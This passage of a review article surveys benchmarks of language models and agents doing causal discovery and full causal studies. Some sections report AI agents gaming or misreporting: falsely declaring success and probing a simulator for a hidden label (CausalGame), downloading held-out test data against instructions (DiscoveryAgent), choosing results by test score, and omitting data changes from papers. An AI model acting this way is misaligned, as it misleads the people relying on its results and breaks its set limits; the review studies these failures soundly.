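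Srivastava and colleagues also measured gains on their four new graphs. Their hybrid runs PC but keeps every link the language model proposed. With the simpler of two independence tests, its F1 was 0.71 on the smaller COVID-19 graph, compared with 0.60 for the language model and 0.07 for PC. On the bus data, its F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.31 for the language model and 0.57 for PC. On the larger COVID-19 graph, which has 63 variables, no method exceeded 0.07.

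These scores probably overstate the language models' accuracy somewhat, because experts drew most of the graphs. Experts and language models learn from the same literature, so an arrow that both got wrong would be scored as correct.

Wu and colleagues object to using a language model's opinions even as a soft prior. Part of their case is that adding a prior to a statistical score lacks mathematical correctness. But Bayes' rule does exactly that. For two graphs $G_1$ and $G_2$ and data $D$,

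$$\log\frac{P(G_1\mid D)}{P(G_2\mid D)} = \log\frac{P(D\mid G_1)}{P(D\mid G_2)} + \log\frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}.$$

If the language model favors $G_1$ by 9 to 1, the last term is 2.2. The addition is valid if the 9 to 1 odds are well calibrated, and there is reason to doubt that they are. In *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (Verma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o judged the variables in Asia two at a time. It proposed about 19 arrows, including all eight true ones, so only 42% of its proposed arrows were correct. One likely reason is that a question about two variables doesn't separate direct from indirect causes. Verma and colleagues concluded that a language model should be treated as a noisy expert. Their method starts from the data, uses a type of graph that can leave arrows undecided, and consults the language model about the most informative ones. It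 produced more accurate graphs than earlier methods.

With enough data, the first term on the right normally outweighs a bad prior. But when the graphs are Markov equivalent and nothing in the equations reveals the causal direction, that term stays at zero however many rows there are, and the language model's prior alone determines the answer. Recalled knowledge is most useful in this situation, but it can't be checked against the data.

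The two hybrids with measured gains give the language model even more influence than a Bayesian prior would. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, no amount of data can remove a link the language model proposed. Batool and colleagues rescale the statistical scores before adding GPT-4o's answer with a fixed weight of 35%, so the answer counts about as much with 100,000 rows of data as with 100.

### The Carnegie Mellon proposal

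Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that language models should be kept out of the calculation altogether, because an arrow in a causal graph means something only if a reader can tell which data, assumptions and algorithm produced it. Once a language model has contributed, the arrow might reflect the dataset, a common belief in the training text, the wording of the prompt or an invented mechanism, and these are hard to separate afterwards. An agent can also obscure where an arrow came from through small decisions, such as silently dropping a variable or adjusting a threshold until the expected result appears.

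Zheng and colleagues propose that an agent may summarize the data, explain the assumptions of different algorithms, run the algorithm that the user picks and help to interpret the graph. It may not supply arrows, directions, priors or causal conclusions. The software has to keep the agent's suggestions separate from the algorithm, make every choice visible and reversible, and record what each result depends on. Background knowledge can be used as a constraint only if the user or a domain expert explicitly approves it. Zheng and colleagues have built an online platform, causal-learn+, on these principles and demonstrate it on a 50-question personality questionnaire with nearly 20,000 respondents.

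They don't measure whether their approach produces better graphs or prevents mistakes. Approval could also become a formality. If a beginner accepts every constraint that an agent mentions, the result is still the language model's prior, even though a person approved it.

Wu and colleagues take a position between the two. They use a language model to suggest where an algorithm should start searching or which changes to try, but choose the final graph using a score based only on the data. This protects against a bad suggestion if the search is thorough, but it doesn't use knowledge that could help choose between equivalent graphs.

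The disagreement is partly about what the graph is for. A biologist who needs twenty candidate arrows to test with knockouts should probably use the hybrid, since the experiments will expose its mistakes. A biologist who wants to cite the graph as evidence has a stronger reason to follow Zheng and colleagues, because an arrow from A to B is not independent confirmation if the language model learned from the literature that A causes B. Running the algorithm with and without the language model's input, and marking the arrows that change, would serve both purposes with little extra work.

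### Why new science gets the least help

A newly discovered causal relation appears in few or no training documents, and Feng and colleagues found that models are less accurate on relations that are mentioned less often. They also cite a study in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal relations between events after January 2022 than on those between earlier events.

Language models have less trouble with an unfamiliar dataset if its variables are familiar. GPT-5.2 had probably never seen the causal graph of the antivirus servers in one of KaPatel and colleagues' tests, but the system's F1 was still 0.82, because labels about memory use and disk activity suggest how the parts interact. F1 was 0.21 on the chemical plant, whose variables are more technical, even with full descriptions. The names of two genes of unknown function would give a language model less information than the labels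 in either test.

Recall can also make causal inference less reliable when a field's consensus is about to be overturned. The training data of a language model trained on the medical literature of 2001 would have included many claims that hormone therapy protects the heart. Using those claims as a prior would have made the model more likely to reach the conclusion that the 2002 trial overturned.

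## AI agents that carry out a whole causal study

In 1993, the economist David Card asked how much an extra year of education raises a man's wages. Men who stay in school longer may also differ in ability or family background, so a plain comparison of wages would mix those differences with the effect of schooling. Card used the presence of a four-year college in a man's county as an instrumental variable. He assumed that a nearby college affects wages only by making people more likely to continue their education. He estimated that each year of schooling raises the logarithm of wages by 0.132, which is a wage increase of about 14%.

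Repeating a causal study means choosing a causal quantity and a design, writing and running the code, and interpreting the result. A pretrained causal model does only the estimation, but an AI agent may do every step. An agent's design errors are harder to notice than code that crashes, because a badly chosen design still produces a normal-looking number.

### Choosing a method

Card's question is one of more than 300 that Acharya, Zhang and colleagues collected in *CauSciBench*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The questions come from published studies, textbook examples, well-known datasets and simulated scenarios. A model receives a dataset, a description of its columns and a question such as "What is the effect of education on earnings?" It has to pick the treatment, outcome and control columns, choose a method and write the code.

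An estimate counts as accurate if it is within 5% of the reference value. For Card's study, that means between 0.125 and 0.139. The study's standard error is 0.049, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.23. The accuracy score therefore measures whether a model reproduces one particular analysis, and a defensible alternative could be marked inaccurate.

Acharya and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-Next-80B. Much stronger models have since overtaken all eight. The table gives percentage scores for four of the tested models on the published studies. The score for the method is an F1 score.

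| Model | Method | Treatment column | Outcome column | Control columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18 | 84 | 93 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 78 | 95 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 79 | 95 | 55 |
| o3 | 65 | 83 | 95 | 52 |

The models usually identified the right treatment and outcome, which the question more or less names. They did much worse at choosing the method and the controls, the steps that require causal reasoning. The most common error, especially among the smaller models, was defaulting to ordinary regression. In Card's study, an ordinary regression would run without an error message and return the association between schooling and wages, including whatever part of it comes from ability.

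GPT-5-mini's method score averaged 54 on published studies and 82 on both the textbook and the simulated questions. Models may have been trained on the answers to famous textbook examples, but memorization is unlikely to explain the gap because the simulated questions were new. Acharya and colleagues point to the messiness of real data, which have more variables, need more preprocessing and come from more complicated designs. Asking for more elaborate reasoning didn't help on the published studies, where GPT-5-mini scored 61 when prompted directly and between 50 and 54 with three prompting strategies that made it reason in steps or write programs.

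All of these tasks begin with a dataset that someone has already found. *InterveneBench* (2026) criticizes CauSciBench for this and asks models to design a study from a description of a policy, with no data supplied.

### Code that runs and gives the wrong number

A model can name the right method and still compute the wrong thing. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVerify*, check an analysis in four layers, which they score separately:

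1. **Method recognition.** The model names the right family of design, such as instrumental variables for Card's question.
2. **Design specification.** The causal quantity, the variables' roles, the sample and the assumptions match a reference design.
3. **Executable implementation.** The code runs.
4. **Estimand recovery.** The code's estimate matches the one that a standard analysis gives on the same data.

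The voucher version of the hormone example shows how an analysis can pass one layer and fail the next. Randomly mailed vouchers raised uptake of the therapy by 20 percentage points and heart disease by 0.2 points, so the therapy's estimated effect was one percentage point. A model could correctly propose the voucher as an instrument, then write code that regresses heart disease on the voucher and reports the coefficient. The code would run, the sign would be right and the standard error would look normal, but the reported 0.2 points is the effect of mailing a voucher, which is a fifth of the therapy's effect.

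For the last two layers, Zhang and colleagues gave seven models 100 simulated scenarios each. They accepted any estimate within 50% of the reference.

| Model | Code ran | Correct | Ran but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 88 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 62 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 72 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| o3 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Kimi (moonshot-v1-128k) | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 32 | 0 |
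| Total | 426 | 360 | 66 |

Of the 426 analyses that ran, 66 (15.5%) failed. Forty gave an estimate that was too far off, and the other 26 gave no usable estimate of the effect. Kimi, the weakest model, accounts for more than half of the failures. Without it, the failure rate falls to 8% (31 of 381). With a stricter tolerance of 10%, the failure rate across all seven models rises to 27%.

The share also depends on the reference used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues at first compared estimates with the effect planted in the simulation, which even a correct analysis can miss by chance in a finite sample. They then changed the reference and later made two improvements to the scoring, which together lowered the share from 56% to 15.5%. They made all three changes after collecting most of the answers. The ranking of the models was the same under the first and last versions of the scoring.

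Far more analyses (274 of 700) failed because their code never ran, partly because of the test conditions. More than half of Gemini's responses hit a length limit. Two open-weight models that Zhang and colleagues added later, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4, also lost most of their points because their code didn't run, and they were rarely wrong when it did.

The most instructive error comes from an earlier prototype and involves a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it, such as students who barely won a scholarship and students who barely missed it. The analyst fits a line on each side, and the gap between the lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect. GPT-4o and DeepSeek both reported an effect of 5.075, while the reference was 1.428. Both had run a standard software package on a truncated range of the data, which left only about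 21 effective observations. A scientist who used one model to check the other would have seen them agree to three decimal places, and would probably have trusted the estimate more.

The models' own confidence doesn't reveal such errors. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to rate its earlier answers, and all but one were about as confident in their wrong estimates as in their right ones.

### Committing to a design before seeing the data

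Zhang and colleagues tested how much the design matters by matching 23 published economics papers with synthetic datasets of the same structure. Each of nine models received a description of the study and committed to a design before being shown what columns the dataset had. It then wrote code to carry out the design. In a parallel run, the same model received the reference design instead.

The models matched both the reference estimate and its standard error 15.0% of the time with their own designs and 51.5% of the time with the reference design. The reference design came with instructions on details such as the form of the standard error, so the gain isn't due to the causal design alone. But matches on the estimate alone rose almost as much, from 21.1% to 53.6%.

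Most of the remaining failures occurred because the code did not run. Among the cases in which a model's code ran under both designs, the success rate rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. Those cases are a favorable selection, but they suggest that a model given a good specification will rarely compute the wrong quantity if it can write working code. The test made writing working code harder than usual by allowing only basic numerical packages and a single attempt.

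Claude models helped to build the reference designs, and the two Claude models in the test benefited most from them. Among the other models, the success rate still rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. On two further studies, for which the researchers had fixed every detail in advance, the entire gain came from the Claude models. It is hard to tell whether those models are better at the task or merely tend to make the same choices as the reference designs.

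A pilot with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how a design error can carry through to the results. The model chose the right family of method in all six tasks. But in one, modeled on a study of forced mining labor in colonial Peru, its design differed from the reference on four critical points, including the target quantity and the variable that defines the cutoff. Its code followed that design faithfully and ran on all 20 versions of the dataset, but the results were wrong every time. In another task, its estimate was about 1,055 times the reference because the two used different units, which the researchers attributed to their own unclear instructions. Since the standard error was off by the same factor, the result looked as statistically significant as the correct one, and only someone who considered the size of the estimate would have noticed the error.

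### Twenty scripts and nine teams of statisticians

Human analysts make such mistakes too, so a fair test compares agents with people who did the same task. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, using the 2016 ACIC competition, whose datasets have also been used to test CausalPFN. In the competition, nine teams of PhD-level statisticians each submitted a script to estimate a treatment effect and a 95% interval for each of 7,700 datasets they couldn't see in advance. Perrett and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions as the teams, 20 times, and ran the 20 scripts it wrote.

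Three scripts crashed. Five others had typical errors of at least 3 standard deviations of the outcome, when an effect of 0.8 already counts as large, and two of these had errors above 100 billion standard deviations. The causes were subtle, such as weighting the sample incorrectly or giving extra weight to the people whose effects were hardest to estimate. Eight scripts did about as well as mid-ranked human teams, but none matched the best teams, and nearly all had intervals that contained the true effect too rarely.

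An average over the 20 scripts would be meaningless, but a scientist who ran just one would have had a 40% chance of a crash or a gross error. An error of 100 billion standard deviations is easy to spot, but an error of 3 might go unnoticed. The human teams had an advantage because they chose to enter and could work on their scripts for longer, while each of Codex's scripts was a first attempt. Codex 5.2 is also well behind current models, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a newer model that can test its own code.

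### Choosing which experiments to run

When the data don't exist yet, an agent also has to decide what to measure. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built simulated systems in which an agent has to find the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects. The variables' names are random strings, so the agent can't rely on prior knowledge of them, and there are no hidden confounders. The agent has a budget, and can spend a little of it to observe some units as they are, or more to run an experiment that fixes chosen variables at one set of values in half of the units and at another set in the other half.

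The difficulty is to separate direct causes from indirect ones. Suppose that $X_1$ affects $X_2$, which affects the outcome $Y$:

$$X_2 = 2X_1 + N_2, \qquad Y = 1.5X_2 + N_Y.$$

Raising $X_1$ by one unit raises $Y$ by 3, although $X_1$ is not a direct cause of $Y$. If a controlled experiment changes $X_1$ while holding $X_2$ fixed, $Y$ doesn't change. The agent could also reach this conclusion without an experiment, because it can observe every variable and regress $Y$ on $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. The coefficient on $X_1$ will be close to zero.

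Liu and colleagues ran 3,802 trials on linear systems and 2,925 on systems with nonlinear effects on the outcome. They traced each wrong answer to where the agent's evidence fell short. By their count, flawed experimental design caused 94.4% of the attributed errors in linear systems and 84.5% in nonlinear ones, and the agent rarely misread good evidence. In the flawed designs, the agent had never tested the variable, had tested it without holding the others fixed, or had used too few units.

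Liu and colleagues also found that in 80% of the linear trials with stored observations, and 68% of the nonlinear ones, the agent had already collected enough rows to identify the direct causes but never computed the estimate. This seems to contradict the first finding, since an agent that already has the data doesn't need a better experiment.

The two findings are consistent because the attribution counts only *experimental* evidence. Suppose an agent collects 100 rows of observations, experiments on $X_1$ without fixing $X_2$, sees $Y$ rise and reports $X_1$ as a direct cause. Liu and colleagues count that as a design error, even though a regression on the 100 rows would have corrected it. To measure how much this matters, they ran the regressions the agent had not run and recounted 3,643 errors in linear systems, treating the agent's evidence as sufficient whenever their regression got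 the variable right.

| What went wrong | Counting experiments only | Counting observations too |
|---|---|---|
| No test that isolates the effect | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| Variable never tested | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| Too few units | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| *Experimental design, total* | *94.0%* | *31.3%* |
| Had the evidence but drew no correct answer from it | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| Still unresolved at the end | 3.6% | 3.6% |

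Liu and colleagues treat the last column as an upper bound on the correction, because the agents never ran those regressions. Even so, "design rather than inference" is too strong a summary, because a scientist who obtains the right data but doesn't analyze them has failed at analysis. The agents lacked a comparison that isolates one variable's effect, which either a better experiment or a better regression could have provided.

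A separate test supports a narrower version of the claim. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 prepared evidence on 15 systems. The model found exactly the right causes in 14 of them when the experiments held the other variables fixed, and in 9 when they didn't. So it can usually interpret good evidence but doesn't reliably notice when an experiment measures the wrong thing.

The percentages also mostly reflect one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 2,876 of the attributed errors. The three other models with at least 20 errors made 215 between them. The full list of 13 model configurations is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Max. On 15 shared systems, two of six models ran about ten controlled experiments per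 trial, and the other four ran at most one. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the exact causes 93% of the time. The two weakest models were right 13% and 33% of the time, even though they had gathered conclusive experimental evidence on only 2% and 5% of the variables.

As a baseline, a short script that used only regressions on observed rows found the exact causes in 98.7% of 300 runs on five types of system. Six language models, with at least five times the budget, did so in 16 of 48 trials. The script succeeds because every variable is visible, which is rarely true in a laboratory. With a hidden confounder, the regression could fail, and the agent would need the experiment.

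### Repairing a broken system

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) give agents a problem closer to a factory engineer's. The output of a greenhouse, a bioreactor or some other production system has dropped, and the agent must find out why and recommend a fix. It has 15 experiments, each on up to 400 units, and about 25 controls to choose from. The controls have realistic names and units of measurement, but the program assigns their causal roles at random, so background knowledge is a poor guide.

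Every system contains a trap for anyone who relies on correlations. The agent passes only if its fix delivers at least 90% of the best achievable improvement *and* its account of the causes is mostly right. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. (These were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 complete the twelve.)

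The next table shows how often the fix worked, whether or not the explanation was right, in percent.

| Trap | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83 | 61 | 65 |
| A control moves the reported outcome but not the true one | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| Too much is as bad as too little | 72 | 61 | 37 |
| A confounded variable looks causal | 61 | 61 | 53 |
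| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| The records are a filtered sample | 56 | 50 | 58 |
| The correlation has the wrong sign | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| Two independent causes | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6 | 0 | 0 |

These models do worst when one good experiment isn't enough, either because the loss has two causes or because the right treatment depends on the subgroup. Classic confounding is much easier for them. A scientist would make the same mistake by finding one real cause and stopping there. Averaged over the nine traps, GPT-6 Astra's fixes worked about 53% of the time, ten percentage points above its pass rate, so some of its working fixes came with a wrong explanation.

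Chen and colleagues traced where each investigation stopped. In fewer than half of the systems, most open-weight models tested a control that could help on its own. The strongest models usually found the right controls but missed the right dose or combination. When an agent tried a fix that worked, it almost always recommended that fix. As in Liu and colleagues' systems, the main difficulty was obtaining good evidence rather than interpreting it.

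In a companion test, agents answer specific questions about effects and probabilities by sampling from a simulated system. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 100% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%, although Gemini almost never repaired a system. GPT-6 Astra answered only 62% correctly but had the best record on repairs. A high score on well-posed causal questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do when it has to work out the question itself.

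### Learning from the drones that came back

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is a test in which agents design a drone by dividing protection among seven parts. The agents see damage only on the drones that survive. In some of the 14 scenarios, bad weather destroys antennas, and a drone with a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find it.

Protecting drones' antennas better can reduce the number of drones that return, even when most survivors have a broken antenna and protection seems the obvious response. Suppose 50 of 100 drones lose their antenna to the weather and 40 of those survive, while only 20 of the 50 with a working antenna do. Two thirds of the survivors then have a broken antenna, but if every antenna had survived the weather, only 40 of the 100 drones would have come back instead of 60.

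An agent can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which the program tests on 1,000 more. The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning in the written report. Many more ended with a good design, but the agents had mostly found it by trial and error.

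According to *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?*, an article from MBZUAI, the university that led the work, the top five models' reports scored near the maximum for experimental design and near zero for causal reasoning. This result and Liu and colleagues' seemingly opposite one can both hold, because Liu and colleagues checked whether trials isolated an effect, and a report can describe a sensible-looking series of trials even if none of them does. The article also quantifies the effect of the missing drones. A balanced sample raised the agents' survival rate by 8.7 percentage points.

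Unlike the agents in ACED, agents in this game often moved away from good designs they had already tried. Small batches may be one reason. With 20 drones, the measured survival rate of a design whose true rate is 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the design can easily look worse than one with a true rate of 60%.

In 39 sessions, an agent declared success although its measured survival rate was well below the winning threshold. Some agents also probed the simulator and found a label that revealed the hidden scenario. This raised survival by 18.5 points on average until the researchers removed the label.

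Claude Opus 4.5 is several generations old. ACED and Causal Discovery Bench used much more recent models, but Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than any model in either test.

### What has reduced the errors

More money helps an agent less than one might expect. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the budget by 125, the share of linear trials in which the agent identified exactly the right causes rose from 17% to 78%. The agent tested more variables, but it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of trials at the largest budget and in none at smaller ones. Its errors now came from testing variables without control rather than from leaving them untested. In nonlinear systems, larger budgets led to more controlled experiments.

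An agent with four basic statistical tools and the smallest budget did better than an agent with no tools and the largest budget, because the tools let it use the rows of data it had bought. A set of more advanced tools for checking causal structure made no difference, because the agent had no structure to check.

Two other changes altered the experiments. Limiting how many units the agent could buy at once raised exact recovery from 21% to 64%, and the share of trials with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. The best limit was 7 units, close to the 6.58 needed for a reliable test. Calculating that figure requires knowing the noise and the smallest effect worth finding, which a scientist may not know at the start. The other change, a written five-step procedure, led three models that had never run controlled experiments to run between 2.7 and 4.5 per trial. Their exact recovery was 87%,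 73% and 40%, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't need the procedure.

Telling a model that it has failed is less useful. Zhang and colleagues gave models one more chance at 136 failed analyses, telling them only whether the code had crashed or the estimate was wrong. Nobody can give the second kind of feedback outside a benchmark. GPT-5 repaired 64% of its failures, o3 36% and Kimi 12%. Most of the successful repairs fixed broken code without changing the type of statistical model. In a second experiment, on the studies matched to published papers, models got at least one dataset right in 23% of the cases where their code had not run at all, but in only 7% of the cases where it had run and given wrong results every time.

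*Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that tries to catch a bad choice of method before estimation. The agent uses a decision tree to choose a method, runs diagnostics on the data, and goes back if the method's assumptions seem to fail. Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026), in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, go further by testing the code on synthetic data with known problems.

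The ARA system starts with one agent that proposes a study design and another that criticizes it until no objections remain. It then simulates one dataset in which the design's assumptions hold and up to three in which they don't. Suppose a town introduces a job program and its average wage rises from 100 to 110, while the wage in a similar town rises from 100 to 104. A difference-in-differences analysis attributes the difference between the two rises, 6, to the program. This assumes that wages in both towns would have grown by the same amount without the program. To test the analysis code, ARA could simulate a program with no effect in a town whose wages were already growing faster. The code passes if it recovers the true effect in the sound dataset and flags the problem in the flawed ones. If the code fails, ARA revises it, for up to 12 rounds. Because these revisions depend on synthetic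 data, ARA can't keep changing the code until the real data give a welcome result, which would be a form of selective reporting.

Girshovitz and colleagues compared ARA with a single script from Claude Opus 4.6 on 33 real studies, each with a precise and a vague version of the question. ARA's estimates were not consistently closer to the published ones than the script's. The script once reported an effect clearly in the opposite direction, on a vague question, and ARA never did, but one case in 33 is too few to show a difference. The two failed in different ways, with ARA more often reporting a problem with the design, declining to call a result causal or giving no confidence interval. In 4 or 5 studies, ARA's interval included zero when the published one didn't.

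An analysis that stops with a warning is usually better than a confident wrong number, but a system that warned about everything would be useless, and the comparison doesn't show how many of ARA's warnings were justified. Some violations also can't be detected from the data alone. For example, the mailed vouchers might affect heart disease by bringing women to a doctor more often. ARA can build that violation into synthetic data, but no code could find it in the real data. An agent can at most state the assumption that this doesn't happen and leave it to someone who knows the clinics to judge, which is close to Zheng and colleagues' proposal that agents supply no causal conclusions of their own. *CausalDS* (2026) tests whether agents decline to answer when an effect isn't identifiable.

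## Automated research systems that choose and report their own results

An agent that carries out a whole study usually also chooses which results to report. AI scientist systems take this furthest, turning a research task into a finished paper without human help. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, picking favorable metrics, and reporting only the best of many attempts (post-hoc selection).

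Both systems do machine learning research, but post-hoc selection distorts a causal estimate in the same way. Luo and colleagues invented a task to rule out memorized answers. A program labels sequences of colored shapes "accept" or "reject" by a hidden rule, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape. The system must develop a method that predicts the labels.

### Benchmarks, leaks and metrics

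Luo and colleagues tested how two automated research systems select benchmarks. Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and were given random names and listed in random order. The list included a supposed best accuracy so far for each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list, which a random draw would do about once in 4,845 runs. The AI Scientist v2 instead favored easy datasets. The easiest of five tiers made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when the prompt left out the earlier accuracies. Both systems chose before running any experiment, so the test can't show whether they would drop a benchmark after a bad result.

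To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a method that knew the hidden rule would score only 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels. Agent Laboratory exceeded that limit in one of 20 runs (71% against 70%) and The AI Scientist v2 in five, three of them with a score of 100%. These scores arose because the systems had evaluated their methods on part of the data or on new data they had generated, not because they had used the test labels. Some of the finished papers didn't mention the change of data.

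Some automated research systems have obtained test data that should have been hidden from them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which introduces a research system of that name, reports that an early run downloaded held-out test data from a benchmark on protein mutations, against instructions. Kosmos, a rival system, retrieved the same benchmark's labels from the internet.

To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues used a task with two equally reasonable accuracy scores. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many different colors. They mislabeled test sequences to lower one score or the other, which would tempt a dishonest researcher to report only the higher one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which score the instructions listed first. When the shape score came first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, whether or not the mislabeling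 had lowered it. When the color score came first, it reported both scores in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 never reported only the higher score, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and substituted another measure.

### Choosing by the test score

Post-hoc selection was the clearest failure. Both systems make several attempts at an experiment, and an automatic scoring step picks the one to develop or report. In each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues found five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so the attempt with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Test data should play no part in choosing a method, so a sound scoring step would make the same choices after the reversal.

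The table shows how often each system chose the best and the worst attempt, as ranked by training and validation results, in 200 trials per column.

| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst of five | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

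Some of this shift could be reasonable caution, because an attempt that does well in validation and badly on test data may contain a bug. But caution doesn't explain why The AI Scientist v2 picked the attempt with the worst validation results almost half the time. Once the test score has influenced the choice, that score also tends to overstate how well the method will do on new data.

### Twenty analyses of an effect that isn't there

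Suppose an agent studies a drug that has no effect. It tries 20 analyses, with different control variables and different rules for excluding patients, and reports the one with the smallest p-value. Each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

Someone who reads only the paper sees a single significant result and assumes that the risk of a false positive was 5%.

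Twenty analyses of the same patients are rarely independent, though. If they all gave the same answer, the risk of at least one false positive would still be 5%. If the test statistics are jointly normal and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the risk is about 42%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 16%. Dependence can also raise the risk. If no two analyses could give a false positive on the same dataset, the risk would be 20 × 5% = 100%, but variations on one analysis are unlikely to behave like that.

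A Bonferroni correction works however the analyses depend on one another. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of analyses, so the best of 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. A reader can apply it only if they know that 20 analyses were run. The correction also assumes that each analysis is valid. If nobody recorded an important confounder, that confounder can make all 20 results significant.

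In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave the coding agent Claude Code data on 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. The agent ran all the pairwise comparisons and reported the strongest significant one, that more educated people had fewer monthly leisure activities (p = 0.019). That result would fail a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. Claude Code mentioned in its answer that it had searched through the comparisons, so a careful reader could discount the finding.

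### Same data, different conclusions

When 29 human teams analyzed the same data on whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave that dataset and two others to AI analysts built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. The other datasets came from US election surveys and a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers. Analysts given the same dataset had to estimate the same quantity, but across 4,946 runs they disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Even the runs an AI auditor approved produced both positive and negative estimates on the election surveys.

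Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Analysts encouraged to search hard for support endorsed the hypothesis more often than analysts told that it was implausible, by 34 percentage points on the surveys and 66 on the randomized trial, where confounding was not a problem. Calling the hypothesis plausible, without asking for support, made much less difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with neutral instructions, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

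Newer models can draw different conclusions from similar estimates when their instructions change. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, running each agent 20 times under each instruction. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in 2 runs that it does. When told to pick the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 runs, while Codex rose only from 3 to 5. When the instructions stated a belief in the hypothesis but didn't ask for matching results, Claude Code rose from 2 to 5 and Codex from 3 to 4, increases that could be due to chance.

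The instruction to match the hypothesis changed the analyses. For example, the share of Claude Code's models that used ordinary regression fell from 60% to 22%. But the share of significant estimates in the requested direction rose only from 19% to 26%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The biggest change was in how Claude Code drew its conclusion. It quoted a rule fixed in advance, such as requiring four of six coefficients to be negative and significant, in 10 of the 20 neutral runs but only 2 of the 20 runs with the instruction.

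The wording of a request can also change what an automated system reports. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling this misconduct, but searched for such results when the request was framed as reporting uncertainty. In their own test, Balani and Panda asked a language model to be brutally critical of results that contained a real effect, and 29 of 30 reports wrongly cast doubt on it.

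The same model never misjudged a confounded result in 120 reports, whatever the pressure, but the summary it received already flagged that the result had failed a robustness check.

### When many laboratories use one tool

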